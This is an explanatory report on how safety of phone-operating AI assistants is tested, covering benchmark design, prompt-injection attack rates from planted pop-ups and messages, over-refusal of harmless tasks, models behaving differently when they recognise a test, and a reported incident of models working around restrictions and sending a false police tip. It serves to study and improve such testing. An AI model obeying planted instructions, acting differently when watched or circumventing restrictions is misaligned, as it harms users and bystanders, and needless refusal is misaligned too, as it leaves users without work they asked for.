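A test for unsafe actions sometimes has to reward an assistant for leaving an errand unfinished, which a test of success would count as a failure. Suppose the shopper's cereal has sold out and the store offers one with nuts. If the test checks that fourteen items were bought, an assistant that buys the substitute passes and one that stops to ask the shopper fails. A test for harm should pass the assistant that asks and fail the one that buys the substitute.

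Tests of whether an agent can complete a task and tests of whether it refuses when it should can use the same tasks, so they are easy to confuse. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents, has 14 high-risk tasks, such as transferring money and deleting messages. A high score on these tasks shows that an agent can make a transfer, but it doesn't show that the agent would refuse one when it should.

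*PhoneHarness* (2026) sorts its safety tasks by the right outcome into those the agent may complete directly, those that need the user's confirmation first, and those it should refuse or leave to the user. For the grocery order, the agent might add the usual milk directly, ask before accepting the nut cereal, and refuse to post twenty fake reviews of the store. The checks also cover side effects, because an agent may ask for confirmation after it has acted, or refuse a task and then change something anyway.

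### Risky tasks and their harmless twins

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first posted in 2024, has 250 tasks in 13 apps on an Android emulator. Of these tasks, 100 are everyday tasks with little risk, 100 are everyday tasks with a serious risk, and 50 contain prompt injection. Some of the everyday tasks come in pairs with the same instruction. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a picture by Bluetooth. The picture is harmless in one version and shows credit card details in the other. Such pairs test whether an agent can avoid the risky action without also refusing the harmless one.

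Ten annotators rated the possible harm from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe), and the researchers classed a scenario as high-risk if its average was above 2. All low-risk scenarios averaged 1.5 or less and all high-risk ones 2.2 or more, partly because the researchers removed several in between. The gap makes the scores easier to interpret, but it means the test leaves out the borderline cases that would be hardest for an assistant.

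The test also has fewer distinct scenarios than its number of tasks suggests. Lee and colleagues report in the extended version that each everyday scenario appears twice, once with a hint about how to complete it, and that the 50 injection tasks are variations on ten scenarios. The everyday dangers fall into four types: unethical activities, private information, bias and offensiveness. None of these covers a wrong delivery address or an unwanted membership, so even a perfect score would barely support those claims about the grocery order.

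The benchmark has two main measures. The goal achievement rate is the share of tasks the agent completes, which for a high-risk task means the harm occurred. The refusal rate is the share of tasks in which the agent refuses or asks for the user's consent. A run ends as soon as the agent asks, so a vague "Continue?" counts the same as a prompt that explains the danger.

The models in the test are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o completed 60% of the high-risk everyday tasks and refused 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of them and completed 73% of the low-risk ones. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, slightly more than Claude, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk tasks and completed only 3%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the best balance between refusing high-risk tasks and completing low-risk ones, though no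 agent refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks.

Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on harmful ones exposes this problem. An agent that always tells them apart scores 100 points, and one that refuses at random scores zero. Phi-4 scores minus 6. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses the same measure for chatbots answering questions about biology. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and distinguished them better.

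Harmless tasks are most informative when they differ from harmful ones only in the danger. Feng and colleagues drew the harmless tasks in Phone-Harm from the same general mix as the harmful ones, which shows how often a check raises false alarms. Exactly matched pairs can also show what caused the false alarms. For the grocery order, a tester could offer the nut cereal as a substitute in one run and a nut-free cereal at the same price in the other. If the assistant asks about both, it is reacting to the substitution and may not have noticed the nuts.

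### Prompting the agent to consider safety first

Lee and colleagues also tested a prompt that makes the agent write down possible dangers before it plans each action. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o refused 6% of high-risk tasks. Adding a list of safety guidelines raised the refusal rate to 10%, and also requiring written safety considerations raised it to 36%. GPT-4o still completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, compared with 84% before.

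The same prompt interfered more with low-risk tasks when it was given to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in tests without images. o1's refusal rate on high-risk tasks rose from 61% to 86%, but its completion rate on low-risk tasks fell from 96% to 84%, and it began refusing 11% of them. o1 also took more than 20 seconds per step, compared with about five for GPT-4o. The effect of a safety prompt therefore has to be measured separately for each model, as was also the case with needless permissions.

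The models often recognised dangers that they didn't avoid as agents. When shown the risky content and asked to classify the risk, GPT-4o recognised 92% of the dangers, but as an agent it avoided only 36%. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 92% and 66%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well both ways. The classification test was easier, because the model was shown the risky content in isolation and told to look for a risk. A good result in a chat test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave on a phone.

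### Misleading content during a task

Prompt injection was a serious weakness even in the early tests. GPT-4o resisted it in 3 of the 50 MobileSafetyBench tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15. The planted content was in a message or post that the agent opened.

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on content that appears while the agent is working. It has 110 cases in 14 apps on an Android emulator. In 75 cases, a misleading pop-up or text message interrupts the task. Another 24 begin with a harmful request from the user, and 11 test how the agent handles sensitive information already on the phone. The overall scores therefore measure more than prompt injection, though the interruptions were the most effective of the three.

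The researchers recorded whether the agent completed the task, followed the attack fully or partly, or simply failed without being deceived. Their vulnerability rate leaves out the simple failures:

vulnerability rate = (full attacks + partial attacks) / (all cases − simple failures)

This adjustment can change which model looks safer:

| Model | Successful attacks, full or partial | Simple failures | Attack rate, all 110 cases | Vulnerability rate |
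|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 37 | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 20 | 32.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 42 | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 28 | 40.9% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 32 | 39.1% | 55.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was deceived ten percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, not counting the cases each model failed for other reasons. Across all cases it looks slightly safer, because it had trouble locating things on the screen and failed twice as many cases without being deceived. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

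In the more recent *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. They planted instructions in ordinary content, including messages, web pages, social posts, files and the replies of connected tools. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instructions at least partly in 66.9% of the runs in which it reached the content. For Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was between 47.5% and 51.6%. Two models specialised in operating screens had rates of 44.3% and 40.4%. Newer models may do much better or worse, so these figures don't establish how vulnerable today's assistants are.

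Instructions in tool replies had the lowest success rate for every model. App functions may therefore have an advantage over screen operation, since they also return results as structured replies. But the study didn't test Android's app functions, and a reply containing a seller's product description could still mislead the model.

Prompting the model not to trust such content cut the attack rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the agent resisted the attack but didn't finish the user's task. These rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash, while tasks completed safely rose by only two for Qwen3.5 and five for Gemini 3 Flash. Leaving a grocery order unfinished is better than buying an unwanted gift card, but it still fails the user.

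Even Aura's 4.4% was too high for the hypothetical limit on unapproved payments, so these agents would certainly need a separate barrier at payment.

### When a weaker agent looks safer

Suppose a tester gives two agents the same 100 grocery orders, each with the dishonest sauce seller's instruction to add a gift card. The results might look like this:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
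| Ignored the instruction or asked the shopper | 72 | 18 |
| Added the gift card | 18 | 12 |
| Got stuck before seeing the instruction | 10 | 70 |

Agent B added fewer gift cards than Agent A, but it saw the instruction only 30 times and obeyed it in 40% of those cases. Agent A saw it 90 times and obeyed it in 20%. If an update made Agent B better at shopping, so that it reached the page as often as Agent A, and it still obeyed the instruction 40% of the time, it would add 36 gift cards instead of 12.

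Any test that puts the danger in a fixed place can understate the risk. As *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent that never reaches that place counts as safe without having faced the danger.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by starting each test at the risky moment. In one example, the user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows a page selling a subscription. The agent can take a safe action, such as asking the user before paying, or an unsafe one, such as tapping the subscription button. It can also fail to do anything useful, for example by tapping an unrelated part of the screen, which avoids the purchase but doesn't show any judgment.

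To find such moments, people first carried out planned tasks on real Android phones. They recorded 4,512 sessions with about 75,000 steps in more than 130 Chinese apps. The researchers screened 14,684 steps and picked out 885 candidates for review. They later added moments of types that were scarce, such as deceptive screens and unnecessary permission requests. From 736 validated moments, they kept 700:

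- 221 in which the agent should get the user's confirmation
- 195 in which it should refuse a harmful request
- 170 in which it might do more than the user asked
- 78 with a deceptive screen
- 36 with an unnecessary permission request.

At each moment, the model received the user's request, the recent actions, the current screen and a rule about what it could do without asking. It then chose the next action. The main results cover the 684 moments that software could score reliably. The table also shows how often each model chose the right action in a separate test of 7,168 ordinary steps.

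| Model | Ordinary steps correct | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
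| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions, just below Gemini's. It avoided unsafe actions 90.5% of the time, which a company could truthfully advertise, but it took a safe action only 19.0% of the time. It never did anything useful on the deceptive screens.

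Skill at ordinary tasks predicted safety poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 did almost equally well on ordinary steps, but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions were safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's. Across the eight models, ordinary skill had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing the safe one. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference between them is large.

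In another experiment, the researchers removed the screenshots from 200 moments and tested five models. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The models did less harm because they could no longer see what they were doing, so reporting only the rate of unsafe actions would make the change look like a major improvement.

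Taking an unsafe action and doing nothing useful are failures that need different remedies. MobileAgent, MAI-UI and GELab-Zero took the unsafe action in 67% to 70% of the cases that called for refusing a harmful request, so they mainly needed better judgment. In the other four groups of cases, 66% to 83% of failures across all models consisted of doing nothing useful. Better screen reading might fix many of these, but the developer would then have to measure unsafe actions again.

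The last column of the table also needs careful reading, because it compares the models on different moments. Gemini took a relevant action at 495 moments and AutoGLM at only 195, which may have been the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only the moments at which both models acted. The rate of unsafe actions across all runs still matters. In the grocery example, Agent B did add fewer gift cards, and that is what its users would experience until the next update. A tester should publish all three outcomes so that readers can calculate either rate.

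### Checking the grader

A safety score depends on who or what decides whether an action was safe. Tang and colleagues specified a safe and an unsafe action for each moment and used software to compare the model's choice with both. The software accepts a tap within about 14% of the screen's width or height from the target, so in an order history it could accept a tap on the row above or below. It also classified 98 requests for the user's help as "nothing useful" because the expected safe action was something else, such as tapping a particular button. Counting all of them as safe would raise AutoGLM's rate of safe actions from 19.0% to 23.5% but wouldn't change the models' ranking.

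Two people independently graded a sample of the results and agreed on 86.1% of typical cases. Because they disagreed on about one in seven, the gap between Claude's rate of unsafe actions (7.9%) and Gemini's (10.4%) is weak evidence of a real difference.

The rule for when an agent must ask the user matters even more. The researchers regraded some of the same answers under a looser rule, which lets an agent proceed if the user's request already gives it enough authority. Gemini's rate of unsafe actions rose from 7.5% to 34.0%, probably because asking again, which the strict rule treated as safe, now counted as wrong. Testers should therefore report the rule with the score, and count needless questions separately from actions that could cause harm.

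Other benchmarks use a language model as the grader. In GhostEI-Bench, GPT-4o's grades matched a human expert's in 93.6% of the cases checked, but all of those cases were runs by agents that also used GPT-4o. MobileWorldSafety uses software to check the phone's final state and leaves only ambiguous runs to a model, which agreed with people on 92.1% of 76 such runs. Checking the final state first is better where possible, because software can establish facts such as whether an order includes a gift card without interpreting screenshots.

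When harm is rare, most of the errands a grader flags may be false alarms, as with automatic checks. People can review the flagged errands, but they also need to check a sample of those the grader passed to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

### Are the planted dangers too obvious?

Some researchers doubt that tests with scripted dangers predict how agents behave in practice. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tests misuse on real phones with real apps, and criticises earlier work for relying on simulated apps and a narrow set of visibly harmful content. Those earlier tests can miss less explicit misuse, such as manipulating reviews or organising false complaints.

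The results of MobileSafetyBench support this criticism. Agents usually refused when a request explicitly mentioned a crime, but often went ahead when it used slang or when the evidence appeared earlier in a conversation. They also missed private information more often in pictures than in text. A test made up mostly of explicit requests would therefore have overstated their safety.

An agent that obeys a crude planted instruction is unlikely to resist a carefully disguised one, so tests with obvious dangers are useful for rejecting unsafe agents. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence for approving an agent.

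Artificial tests can also exaggerate the risk. They put a danger in every run, so a 50% attack success rate does not mean that attacks would succeed in half of all errands. Most also test a model in a research framework, without the protections of a finished product. For example, Gemini's separate virtual display should keep out many of the pop-ups and messages used in GhostEI-Bench, though it would not block misleading text inside the store's own app.

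Tang and colleagues partly answer the objection by using screens from real apps. In 79% of their cases, the danger comes from the context rather than the user's instruction. But their collection could include only moments that a person or a screening step had recognised as risky. If the store selected the address of the shopper's mother without alerting the shopper, anyone who didn't know where the groceries were supposed to go might not notice the danger.

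A tester could cover such cases by starting with the claims instead of with dangerous-looking screens. For the grocery order, the tester would run several hundred ordinary test orders, preselecting the wrong address in a few and leaving a free trial ticked in a few others, without any warning. The tester would then check the address and the membership in every order, even those that seemed to go well.

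## Comparing test results with behaviour on real phones

Testers control the account, so they can plant a wrong address or a pre-ticked free-trial box. Nobody prepares a shopper's phone this way, and it may have milk left in the cart, an expired login and a store app that changed overnight. Some of these differences make test scores too high, while others make them too low.

### What a test leaves out

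Many commercial apps detect emulators and will not run on them, according to *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent trained mainly on real devices. Researchers who rely on emulators therefore tend to test system tools and open-source apps. They miss the problems that commercial apps cause, such as expired logins, payment authentication, fraud controls and checks that the user is human.

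Test accounts are also tidier than real users' accounts. *APPSim-Bench* resets each app before every task, which makes the runs comparable. But *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) warns that simplified test environments don't fully capture the account states, changing pages and business rules of real apps. If a test account for the grocery order holds only one past order and one saved address, the assistant can't choose the wrong order or address.

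| In a typical test | On a shopper's phone | Likely effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
| An emulator with simple apps | Commercial apps | Too high |
| An account reset before each task | Leftover milk, several addresses | Too high |
| One fixed version of each app | Updates at any time | Too high after a redesign |
| No logins or checks for a human user | Either can stop an errand | Too high |
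| A complete instruction | "Get the usual groceries" | Too high, unless the assistant can ask |
| No money at stake | Declined cards, changing prices, a shopper who cares about the bill | Either way |
| Deliberately difficult tasks | The same errand every week | Too low |
| Any app the tester chooses | Only apps the maker has selected | Too low |
| The assistant has to finish the task | The shopper checks the cart and pays | Too low |

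Using pretend money in a test has effects that are hard to predict, because it changes how people behave as well as how the app behaves. A simulated store may accept every card, which makes the task easier. A volunteer may approve a cart too quickly because the money isn't real, but one who suspects that the researchers have planted a mistake may check it more carefully than a shopper would at home.

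The last three rows show how a finished product can seem more reliable than the agent inside it. Google can keep Gemini out of an app until it works well there. Gemini also stops before payment, so a shopper who notices the wrong cereal can replace it at checkout. The errand then ends well, but a benchmark would record it as a failure.

A tester can measure some of these effects by adding one disturbance at a time. *RealGUINoise* (2026) provides a benchmark for this that works with either an Android emulator or a connected phone. The benchmark puts each disturbance into the app or the task's files without changing the agent's instructions, so every agent faces the same disturbance. For the grocery order, a tester could run 100 orders with an empty cart and 100 with milk already in it, then compare the results.

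### The same tasks on a simulated and a real phone

The most direct comparison comes from *MobileGym*, which tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the same 59 tasks in its simulator and on a real phone. The model completed 33.9% of them in the simulator and 32.2% on the phone. After training in the simulator, it completed 76.7% there and 72.9% on the phone. Scores on the phone were only 1.7 percentage points lower before training and 3.8 points lower after it.

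These small gaps are encouraging, but the choice of tasks limits what they show. The researchers started with 256 tasks and set aside 189 that the model had almost always failed in the simulator, both before and after training. They then dropped eight of the remaining 67 because those involved irreversible actions or account states they couldn't reproduce on a real phone. A grocery order that ends in a payment could have been left out for either reason.

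The phone results also come from a single attempt at each task. With 43 successes in 59 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is about 60% to 83%. The trained model could therefore be anywhere from 16 points worse on the phone than in the simulator to 6 points better.

Grading errors could easily have hidden the difference. People reviewed all 118 runs on the real phone and found that a language model had graded 12 of them (10.2%) wrongly. A second model also made 12 errors, partly on different runs. This error rate is much larger than the gaps the researchers were trying to measure, so the human review was essential.

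The trained model also needed more steps on the phone. Successful tasks that changed something took an average of 12.2 steps, compared with 10.1 in the simulator. Real apps can have requirements that a simulator leaves out. For example, one Reddit community required users to label a post before submitting it. The untrained model tapped the disabled "Post" button until it ran out of steps, while the trained model found the missing label.

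On a real phone, the tester can no longer see everything the agent changed. In the simulator, software compares all the data before and after a task. It found changes unrelated to the task in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs, depending on the model.

### When the real phone looks easier

Comparing scores from tests that use different tasks can be misleading. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* says that a model that performs well in simulation "often fails on real devices". Yet eight of the nine models in the following table scored higher on the report's real-phone test, MobileWorld-Real, than on the simulated MobileWorld tasks.

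| Model | Simulated, 117 tasks | Real phones, 409 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 32B | 43.9% | 32.4% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 30B | 17.1% | 33.0% |

Many of the real-phone tasks are probably easier than the simulated ones, which are long and often involve several apps, so the higher scores on real phones don't mean the models work better there. The ranking also changes, with Gemini sixth in simulation and third on real phones.

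MobileWorld-Real also leaves out some difficulties of real use. It avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, cart or bank card, because these couldn't be set or restored reliably. A request to "reorder last week's groceries" depends on all three. It also excludes from the success rate runs that fail because of human-verification checks, expired logins or network faults, and reports them separately.

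The Xiaomi team's agent shows the opposite pattern, scoring 78.9% on AndroidWorld and 72.0% on the team's own real-phone benchmark. Here too the tasks differ, so the seven-point drop doesn't measure how much harder real phones are. The phones also received tasks only when they were ready for them. Staff prepared them by installing the apps, signing in to the accounts, dealing with distractions such as permission prompts and remotely repairing expired logins.

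It would be more informative to run the same errands under both conditions and publish every errand that had to be left out of the real-phone test, but this is difficult at scale. *PersonalAlign* (2026) notes that someone has to inspect each run on a real phone by hand, and that results vary with the app version, the phone model and other conditions, so it relied mainly on recorded tasks.

### What reviewers found

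Reviewers use finished products on their own phones, with real accounts. When Apple released Siri AI in September, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests. In *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, Snell (2026) reports "some surprising successes and a few failures", and says the failures showed that Siri AI needs to connect to more apps, including Health. Snell doesn't say how many requests failed.

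In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), Pogue later published a log of requests from one busy day, which Pogue says was chosen to show Siri AI's potential. The log lists 14 requests between Wednesday evening and 8 p.m. on Thursday, two of which went wrong. Siri AI couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Apple's Tim Cook, though it did find photos taken at Apple's headquarters. When asked for the closest food of any kind, it gave directions to a vending machine inside a locked government building.

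Those 14 requests were not a random sample. If they had been, they would suggest a success rate of between about 60% and 96%. Most were for information, such as a flight time or a hotel membership number. Only a few changed anything, for example by correcting a word in a message or sending a photo to Pogue's wife. The log therefore provides very little evidence of whether an assistant would order the right groceries.

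Other users had mixed experiences:

- podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, describes Siri AI finding the email that confirmed an old donation in a second or two, but calls it "very hit or miss" for requests made on long walks.
- Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, found it very capable but complained that it took several seconds to pause audio.
- Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, found an earlier test version good at routine requests after a month of daily use, but often managed to break it.
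- Cult of Mac repeated Apple's three main demonstrations with personal data on an early test version, and nearly all of the requests worked.

Apple presumably chose those demonstrations because they worked well, so repeating them is a fair check of its advertising but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often Siri AI fails.

The reviews of Gemini describe tasks closer to the grocery order. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) asked it to compare rides to the airport on Uber, add a few groceries on Blinkit and repeat an old coffee order on Zomato. Gemini checked the ride prices and confirmed that they included no surge pricing. The two orders were also satisfactory but needed "a bit of back-and-forth", which could mean anything from one sensible question to several corrections. Gemini left the payments to Singh.

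Gemini added a free dessert to Siddiqui's single Zomato order, and Siddiqui welcomed it. Under the first claim for the grocery order, an unrequested item counts as an error unless the shopper approves it. The assessment therefore depends heavily on who is judging, and it might have been quite different if the dessert had contained nuts.

In a third trial, Gemini ordered a coffee and a donut through DoorDash in a little over two minutes. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* says Gemini handled "the entire checkout process", although Google says Gemini stops for the user to pay. The reviewer's wording may have been imprecise. Siri AI, then in a test version, couldn't complete the same task.

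In all of these trials, the reviewers knew which product they were judging. Pogue had grown "more and more excited" while using the test version all summer. Singh watched Gemini instead of doing something else because it was so fascinating, and someone who is watching can catch mistakes that a shopper in another room would miss. In a fairer trial, people would fill some of the carts by hand, and a grader would check every cart without knowing which ones the assistant had filled.

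Success in a few errands is weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all 125 of Pogue's requests had succeeded and represented normal use, they would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 2.4%. Press coverage can make such evidence sound stronger. The headline of Christoffel (2026), *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, turns Pogue's tests into a list of abilities. Reviews are better for finding unexpected kinds of failure. A benchmark designer might never think of a vending machine that is nearby but behind a locked door.

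The makers have much better data. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2025), an Apple executive said in March 2025 that Siri features the company had delayed worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. This shows that Apple had measured a success rate and considered it too low for release, but the figure describes an earlier system and isn't evidence about Siri AI today. Google's pages about Gemini give no success rate.

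### When a model recognises a test

A test could also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Clues may include the clock in AndroidWorld, which is set to October 2023, and the apps in MobileGym, whose layout and icons differ slightly from those of the real apps. A model that notices might be more careful, which would inflate its safety score. It might also be less careful, because a mistake in a simulated banking app would not lose anyone real money.

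MobileGym shows how hard such behaviour can be to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 64.3% of its simulated payment tasks and 71.4% of another group of risky tasks, which included large transfers and bulk deletions. The researchers found no sign that any model had refused, and concluded that the models lacked caution. That may be right, but the model might also have treated the bank as unreal, or accepted that the user had asked for the transfer. The researchers' comparison with a real phone can't settle this because they excluded irreversible actions.

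A tester could give the assistant two versions of the same risky errand, one of them more obviously a test. In the grocery example, one account might belong to "Test User 7" and contain three products, while the other has an ordinary name and two years of orders. If the assistant accepts an unwanted membership in 2 of 500 orders in the first account and 15 of 500 in the second, the obvious test understates how often it makes this mistake. The tester could then change one clue at a time to find out which ones affect the assistant's behaviour. If the model's written reasoning mentions a test, that is useful evidence that it recognised one, but a model may also recognise a test without writing this down.

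The two versions might also produce the same result because the model recognises both as tests. The maker should therefore compare the test results with the model's behaviour after release, for example by checking how often the store's records show a membership that the shopper didn't request.

### Testing without delivering the groceries

Testers can make a test more realistic by using test accounts on a live service, such as an online store. With the store's agreement, they could fill the accounts with old orders, similar addresses and abandoned carts, and pay with a card that the store recognises but never charges. The assistant would then use the real app with its current pages. The store would have to stop each order before anyone packed it, and restore the account afterwards. It might also need to switch off its fraud controls for these accounts, in which case the test would not show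 how the assistant handles them.

The maker could also record what the assistant would do without letting it act. Volunteers would shop by hand while the assistant suggested each next step in the background. If the shopper selected "Home" and the assistant would have selected the mother's address, the maker would learn about the mistake without a delivery going wrong. The volunteers would have to consent, because the maker would collect details of their real shopping.

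This method works best for individual decisions, such as choosing an address. It is less informative about whole errands because the shopper keeps the assistant on track. If the assistant would have opened Friday's order by mistake, the test can't show whether it would have noticed and gone back. A disagreement doesn't prove that the assistant is wrong. People choose the wrong address too, probably more often than the limit of 1 in 100,000, so someone has to find out what each shopper wanted.

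### When a test affects outsiders

Live tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

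In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). These incidents didn't involve phone assistants, but a phone assistant can also fill in forms and send messages. A grocery test that went wrong could send a driver to an empty house or leave a false complaint about a seller.

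A tester needs barriers that don't depend on the assistant's cooperation. The test phone could connect only to services that have agreed to take part, and software outside the assistant could block messages and payments. Someone should also compare the services' records with the test plan every day, because an assistant that has done something unexpected may not report it. Some tests are too risky to run live. For instance, planting a dishonest seller's instructions in a real store could mislead other customers' assistants, so that test should use a copy of the store.

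Excluding dangerous actions from live tests biases the results, because the remaining tasks are safer. A maker should test the excluded actions in simulation and say clearly that the live results don't cover them.

### Releasing gradually and testing again

The first release can be a limited test. Gemini's screen automation, for example, started on one series of Samsung phones and reached more apps, phones and countries in stages. Faults affect fewer people in a slow release, but it is useful as evidence only if the maker checks the results before each expansion.

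If the first group of shoppers places 10,000 grocery orders a week, one week without a wrong product would be more than enough to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. The limit for wrong addresses is 1 in 100,000, which needs about 300,000 orders without a wrong address, or 30 weeks. A group placing a million orders a week would provide the same evidence in about two days, but many more people would be exposed if the assistant turned out to be unsafe. If the true rate of wrong addresses were 1 in 10,000, the smaller group would have about one a week and the larger group about 100.

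The maker has to look for errors itself, because users won't report all of them. A shopper may never mention that the assistant ordered an extra carton of milk. The first users may also be unrepresentative. They tend to own new phones and to be curious about the feature, and they may check its work more carefully than later users will. Inviting a random selection of owners would reduce this problem, though only willing people would take part.

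Evidence from one version may not apply to the next. The maker can change the model, the store can redesign its app, and either change can happen without the shopper noticing. After an update, the tester should repeat the same errands from the same starting states and compare them one by one. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 200 errands and the new one fails 18. The success rate has dropped from 95% to 91%, but the individual results are more informative:

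| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 176 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 4 |

The update fixed six errands and broke 14. If it had made no difference overall, each of these 20 changes would have been as likely to be a fix as a failure, and 14 or more would have been failures about 6% of the time. This is a reason to rerun the 14 newly failed errands several times before releasing the update. If any of the failures was a payment the shopper hadn't approved, the maker should hold the update back without waiting for more data.

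An update can also break the test itself. According to *MobileGym*, the rules that another real-phone benchmark uses to check results can fail after a minor change to an app or an unexpected pop-up. A tester who sees a sudden drop in scores should therefore inspect some failed runs before attributing the drop to the assistant.

Repeating the full test every day would be too slow and expensive, but a few daily test errands in each app can catch large problems. If a redesign of a grocery store's app makes half of all orders fail, five independent test orders have about a 97% chance of including at least one failure. The maker could then disable orders from that store until it has tested the new version. Five orders would almost certainly miss a fault that affects 1 order in 1,000, so the maker still needs to run the full test after each significant update.

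## Recording, undoing and answering for errors after release

An assistant that only just met the hypothetical limit for wrong products could still send thousands of shoppers the wrong groceries every week. Those shoppers will want to know what happened and who will pay for it, and both answers depend on records begun before the error occurred.

### Watching the assistant work

While Gemini operates an app, the user can select "View progress" and watch each step. If the user switches to something else, a notification chip stays at the top of the screen and can't be dismissed. According to an analysis of Android's source code (utzcoz, 2026), the live view works by copying the assistant's virtual display to one that the user can see. Android can also mark each touch with a red circle and pass the user's own touches through to the app, so the user can take over without starting again.

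The chip would reveal an assistant that started a task nobody had asked for. It is less help in catching mistakes in a requested task, because it looks the same whether the groceries are going to the right house or the wrong one. Users need a history of what the assistant did while they weren't watching, because following the live view from start to finish would take about as much effort as doing the shopping themselves.

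In May, Google promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" include a history showing which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. Reports conflict on whether it has shipped. 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2* describes an "AI assistant activity" entry and says the feature arrived with Android 17. But on August 31, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported that the new dashboard wasn't out yet, and that a separate "Agents" page in the beta was still empty. Google's beta notes (2026), which run to October 16, don't mention the history, and neither does the summary of the stable November release in HelenTech's *Google、Android 17 QPR2 を Pixel 向けに配信* (2026). An assurance case shouldn't count the history as a safeguard until a tester has found it on an ordinary phone.

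A phone with several assistants also has to show which one is acting. Counterpoint Research's *Agentic AI Makes Privacy & Security Scorecard 2026* (2026) points out that on Samsung's flagship, the controls for Galaxy AI don't necessarily apply to Gemini or Bixby, so the owner may not know which service is acting or where the data is going.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the shopper learns on Thursday morning that Tuesday evening's order went to their mother's house. A 24-hour list would no longer show the errand. Even on Tuesday night, it would have shown only that Gemini used the store's app.

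Android keeps a longer record of calls to app functions. utzcoz found that a database on the phone stores the assistant, the app, the type of trigger, the time and the duration of each call, and that Android deletes the entry after seven days. According to Google's *AppInteractionAttribution*, the trigger can be a user's query or a task the user scheduled, and the record can link to the original interaction. That could help if a shopper denied having asked for groceries at all. But the database has no column for the function called, the values sent or the result, so a correct order and one sent to the wrong address would leave almost identical rows. For screen operation, utzcoz describes only notifications and a running list of the apps an assistant is operating.

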